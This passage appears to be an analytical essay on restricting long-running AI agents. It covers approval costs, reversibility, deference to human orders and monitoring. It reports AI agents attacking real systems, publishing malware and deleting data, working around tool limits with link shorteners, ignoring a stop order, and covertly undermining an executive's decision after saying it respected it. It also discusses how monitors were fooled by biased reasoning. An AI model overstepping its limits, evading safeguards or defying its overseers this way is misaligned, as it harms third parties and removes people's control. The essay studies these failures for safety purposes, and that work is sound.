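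The first premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a longer run is more likely to contain an error simply because it has more actions. That higher chance of error is no reason to restrict long runs in particular. If every action carries the same risk, ten runs of 20 actions contain as many errors on average as one run of 200.

On the strong reading, each action becomes riskier as the run goes on. This happens to some agents, for instance when old errors and similar-looking text build up in the context or when compaction deletes a rule. But the leading models now run a simulated vending business for a year with no sign of getting worse.

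Length also matters because it usually means less supervision. Someone who reads every reply in a short chat checks the model's work without extra effort. In a ten-hour run, nobody checks the work unless the company arranges it.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Command-line agents repaired only about half of the errors that their own checks exposed. In a more serious example, Claude models attacked real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. According to Anthropic, the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely to see the results as signs of a real system.

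So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but misread it in the middle of its task. This is a reason to have a fresh copy check the work, though that copy can still share the original's other blind spots.

In another run, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 did identify its target as real, and it stopped at once. But when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

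### Irreversible actions

The third premise is hardly in doubt. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Deleting the package from PyPI would not have removed it from those 15 systems. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Restoring the records from a backup would not undo the copying.

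Whether an action is reversible also depends on the software around the agent. If a mail program holds every message for ten minutes, a person can cancel one before it goes out. A database can hide deleted records for a month before erasing them. These changes may cost less than having a person approve every email and deletion, so a company should consider them first.

Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the error in time, and many errors stay hidden for most of a run. Damage to a document can go unnoticed even longer, because the user may not open the affected page for weeks.

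### What an approval is worth

The fourth premise depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent makes five irreversible payments in one job, and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.995^5 ≈ 2.5%

If a reviewer checks every payment and catches 90% of the errors, the error rate per payment falls to 0.05%, and the chance of harm falls to

1 − 0.9995^5 ≈ 0.25%

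The five approvals therefore reduce the chance of harm by about 2.2 percentage points. If H is the cost of the harm and c is the cost of one approval, review is worthwhile when 0.0222 × H is greater than 5c, that is, when the harm costs more than about 225 times as much as one approval. An approval that takes two minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time costs $2, so review is worthwhile if a wrong payment would cost more than about $450. On these figures, the company should review a $5,000 payment to a new supplier but not a $50 refund.

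For a single action with error rate e and a reviewer who catches a share r of the errors, review pays when

H > c / (e × r)

This formula gives 222 for the payments. The five-payment calculation gave 225 because it counts the harm only once even if two payments go wrong. The number of actions does not appear in the formula, because a longer job needs more approvals but they prevent proportionally more harm. Length changes the answer only if it changes the error rate or how well the reviewer works.

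| Error rate per action | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Harm above which review pays, at $2 per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | $111 |
| 0.5% | 90% | $444 |
| 0.5% | 50% | $800 |
| 0.5% | 10% | $4,000 |
| 0.05% | 90% | $4,444 |

H, the average cost of an error, is hard to estimate when a few errors cost far more than the rest. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer and Meinke, reports estimates of the cost of coding agents' mistakes in 25,400 sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total, and the costliest 10% for 57%. A company that looked at only a few dozen sessions could easily miss the most expensive kind of mistake.

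Even 25,400 sessions leave the worst losses very uncertain. Two statistical curves fit the Apollo data about equally well, but with 10,000 times as many sessions, the most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and $760,000 under the other. When estimates differ this much, a cap on how much an agent can spend or delete is more useful than a finely calculated approval threshold, because the cap limits the loss even if the company has the error rate wrong.

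### Approvals, fixed rules and deference

The evidence is strongest for approval steps, because they can stop a harmful action regardless of why the agent chose it. The approver can also be software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

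Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents it had analysed most closely. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifier for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what had happened in each case, and the same software may do worse against a new kind of failure.

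A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors treated this as true and found no real harm. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation could make the same mistake. To check a payment, the reviewer needs to see the invoice and the account number as well as the agent's statement that they match.

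How well a fixed rule works depends on where the developer puts it. The Decoder reports Anthropic's early view that a prompt listing off-limits systems might have prevented the incidents. The original prompts did not say which systems the models could attack, which gives this view some support. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

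But a written limit is not always enough. Anthropic's later tests included a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. When Anthropic replicated the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the situation was simulated. That was true in this case, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. They are still far too high for a company to rely on the prompt alone when software could block the action.

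Deference to human correction means that a model accepts an order to stop or change course even when it disagrees. The argument from unreliability supports deference most clearly when the order is to stop. Suppose an agent thinks such an order is a mistake, and let q be the probability that it is right. If it obeys an order that was mistaken, the company loses a delay that costs d. If it ignores an order that was correct, the company suffers a harm H. Ignoring the order is better only if

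q > H / (H + d)

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the agent has to be more than 99% sure it is right before it ignores an order. Models' stated confidence is often much too high, so a model that makes this judgement for itself will ignore too many orders.

The argument is much weaker when a person orders the agent to do something, because the person may be the one making the mistake. If a manager insists on paying a fraudulent invoice, obeying causes the harm. Deferring to people about facts is even worse, as with the models that agreed a square has five sides. A model can be too reluctant to stop while also being too easily persuaded about everything else.

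There is also less evidence that models reliably defer when it matters. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails carried on after she told it to stop, though it may have lost track of its instructions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent called Atlas raised a concern with a fictional chief executive, who decided to proceed anyway. Atlas understood the decision and said it respected it, but then worked against it, apparently for ethical reasons. It tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, helped a junior employee leak the evidence.

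Deference also requires the software to let an agent stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A command that ends the run and alerts a person is very easy to add, and it gives an agent with doubts a better option than continuing.

### Distrusting a long chain of reasoning

An agent that works for hours may conclude that it should break a rule. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It includes a short list of absolute prohibitions that the model is meant to follow even if an argument for breaking one seems plausible to it, including an argument it came up with itself.

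One reason for this policy is that errors accumulate in reasoning as they do in actions. A chain of 30 steps, each 98% likely to be right, has only a 55% chance of being sound. But many arguments aren't single chains, because several independent reasons may support the same conclusion.

A better reason is that breaking a serious rule is very rarely the right choice. Suppose it is right in one situation in 1,000. The model's reasoning correctly recommends it in 90% of those situations, but also mistakenly recommends it in 2% of the others. When the model concludes that it should break the rule, the chance that it is right is

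(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

Even if the model made this mistake ten times less often, it would be right only 31% of the time. The same effect makes most positive results wrong when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, and it applies to short arguments as well as long ones.

Length alone is a poor reason to distrust a model's reasoning. In the tests by Hägele and colleagues, longer attempts at a question were about as accurate as shorter ones, and reasoning kept Qwen3 models from copying their earlier mistakes. A general instruction to distrust long reasoning could therefore make a model worse at ordinary work. The instruction makes more sense if it applies only when the model concludes that it should take an action the rules forbid.

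The Anthropic incidents support the policy in one respect. Mythos 5's mistakes were systematic, and more reasoning of the same kind would not have corrected them. It kept interpreting evidence in ways that allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". Several times, when it saw a sign that the internet was real, it noted that its next step would work either way. When Anthropic edited the run to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it hardly changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

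The incidents also show the policy's main weakness, which is that a model may not realize it is breaking a rule. Mythos 5 concluded that attacking the system was harmless because it was simulated, and Opus 4.7 concluded that its target was part of the exercise. An instruction to be suspicious of arguments for breaking rules might not have affected either model.

Models often have to decide that a rule doesn't apply, so telling them to distrust every argument of that kind would be impractical. A security exercise, for example, can involve attacking a simulated computer, and a model that refused to consider whether its target was simulated would be useless for it. It would be more practical to tell the model to confirm with a person before acting on such an argument when the action would be harmful if the argument were wrong.

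Another criticism is that the rule itself may be wrong. In the example above, the model is right to break it in about 4% of the cases where its reasoning recommends this. If obeying the rule in those cases did more than 22 times as much harm as wrongly breaking it in the other cases, the policy would do more harm than good. Defenders of the policy can reply that a model that follows it can still refuse to take part and report the problem, which limits the harm from a bad rule. This reply is weaker if nobody acts on the report. Whether Atlas was right to go further depends on how bad the problem was and how often an agent in its position would be mistaken.

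### Getting around a restriction

Some unwanted actions have causes other than lost coherence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups incidents into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases, it worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier attacks.

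An agent that has lost coherence forgets its task or misunderstands its situation, like the vending agent that declared its business dead. An agent that uses a link shortener to get past a limit is still pursuing its task. It has recognised the obstacle and found a way around it that the people in charge would not allow.

The Mythos 5 attack shows how much coherence this can involve. To publish its package on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents. They therefore differ from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for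 instance to protect another model.

Making agents more reliable at finishing tasks will not necessarily make them better at respecting restrictions. An agent that stays on task for longer also has more time to find a way around whatever blocks it, and even a model that never forgot an instruction could do this. Unreliability is therefore only part of the case for limits. Working around restrictions has to be studied as a separate problem, and models need separate training to avoid it.

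Software limits can help with both problems, but only if they cover every route. Claude used link shorteners to get around the fetch tool's limits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations altogether after the October report. This closes the route much more firmly, but it also makes it harder to learn how the models behave on the real internet.

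### Tired reviewers and blocked work

Limits may not last through a long session, because a rule in the context can lose influence or disappear in compaction. This objection is a reason to put the rule in the surrounding software, or to supply it again after each compaction, rather than to go without one.

Reviewer fatigue is a harder problem. With an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer sees about 199 correct requests for every wrong one, and may start approving requests without reading them. If the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 10%, the harm an error must cause to justify a $2 approval rises from $444 to $4,000. A careless review can be worse than none if other people rely on it and stop checking.

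Companies can respond by asking for fewer approvals. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and five are irreversible, the reviewer should see only those five. The 90% is a guess until a company tests it, for example by slipping in requests that it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops.

Limits also block useful work. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of correct actions, and each refusal costs as much as 20 approvals. The harm needed to justify review then rises from $444 to about $532. This is a modest increase, but a complete ban costs much more because it gives up all the value of the action. If an action is worth $20 to the company each time, the choice between no limit, approval and a ban looks like this:

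| Cost of an error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under $444 | No limit |
| $444 to $36,000 | Approval |
| Over $36,000 | Ban |

The table assumes the same 0.5% error rate, a $2 approval, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and never wrongly refuses an action. A ban becomes worthwhile when the errors the reviewer misses cost more per action, on average, than the $18 left after paying for the approval. For most office work, this favours approvals over bans. Bans make sense for actions, such as publishing malware, that have very little legitimate value or could cause enormous harm.

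### If agents keep getting more reliable

Falling error rates weaken the case for many limits. The time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every four months. If an agent's error rate per action halved at the same pace, it would fall from 0.5% to about 0.06% in a year, and the harm needed to justify a $2 approval would rise from $444 to about $3,600. A company that kept its old approval rules would then waste employees' time on many approvals.

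The improvement is real but uneven. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which success measures and information to focus on. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading several-week research projects.

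More reliable agents can also cause more harm in total, because companies give them more to do. If the error rate falls to an eighth while the number of actions grows tenfold, the number of errors rises by 25%. Scheurer and Meinke add that tests and training mostly target common failures that do little harm. These common failures can become rarer while the severe ones continue.

A company should therefore relax its limits one kind of action at a time, as evidence comes in. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent actions without an error. Approvals help provide this evidence, because careful reviewers leave a record of how often the agent was wrong. Once the record is long enough, the company can drop approval for refunds, say, and keep it for changes to suppliers' bank details.

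### Whether incoherence makes models safer

Some people instead conclude that unreliability may make constraints less necessary, because a model that can't keep to a plan can't carry out a hidden one either. Hägele and colleagues' results on inconsistent errors give this idea some support.

Anthropic's assessment of its own models relies partly on a similar idea. Its *Risk Report* (2026) begins the section on misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without the company noticing. The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

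METR reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

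The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Limited capability differs from incoherence, since a model may lack the skill to hide its actions even if it never loses track of a goal. But incoherence also limits what a model can do, especially when a plan takes weeks and spans many sessions. If the chance of following the plan at each step rises from 90% to 99.9%, the chance of completing a 100-step plan rises from almost zero to about 90%.

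The protection that incoherence provides therefore disappears as agents become more reliable. This is a problem for anyone who opposes constraints by arguing both that agents are becoming reliable enough to work without limits and that they are too incoherent to carry out harmful plans. As agents become that reliable, they also become able to carry out long plans, including harmful ones, while agents too incoherent to do so still make the ordinary mistakes that approvals are meant to catch. An opponent would have to argue that agents can become reliable at their assigned work while remaining unable to pursue anything else, but the same skills seem likely to serve both.

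METR's reviews suggest that nobody should count on limited capability for long. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the much stronger July models, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR separately estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to three times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
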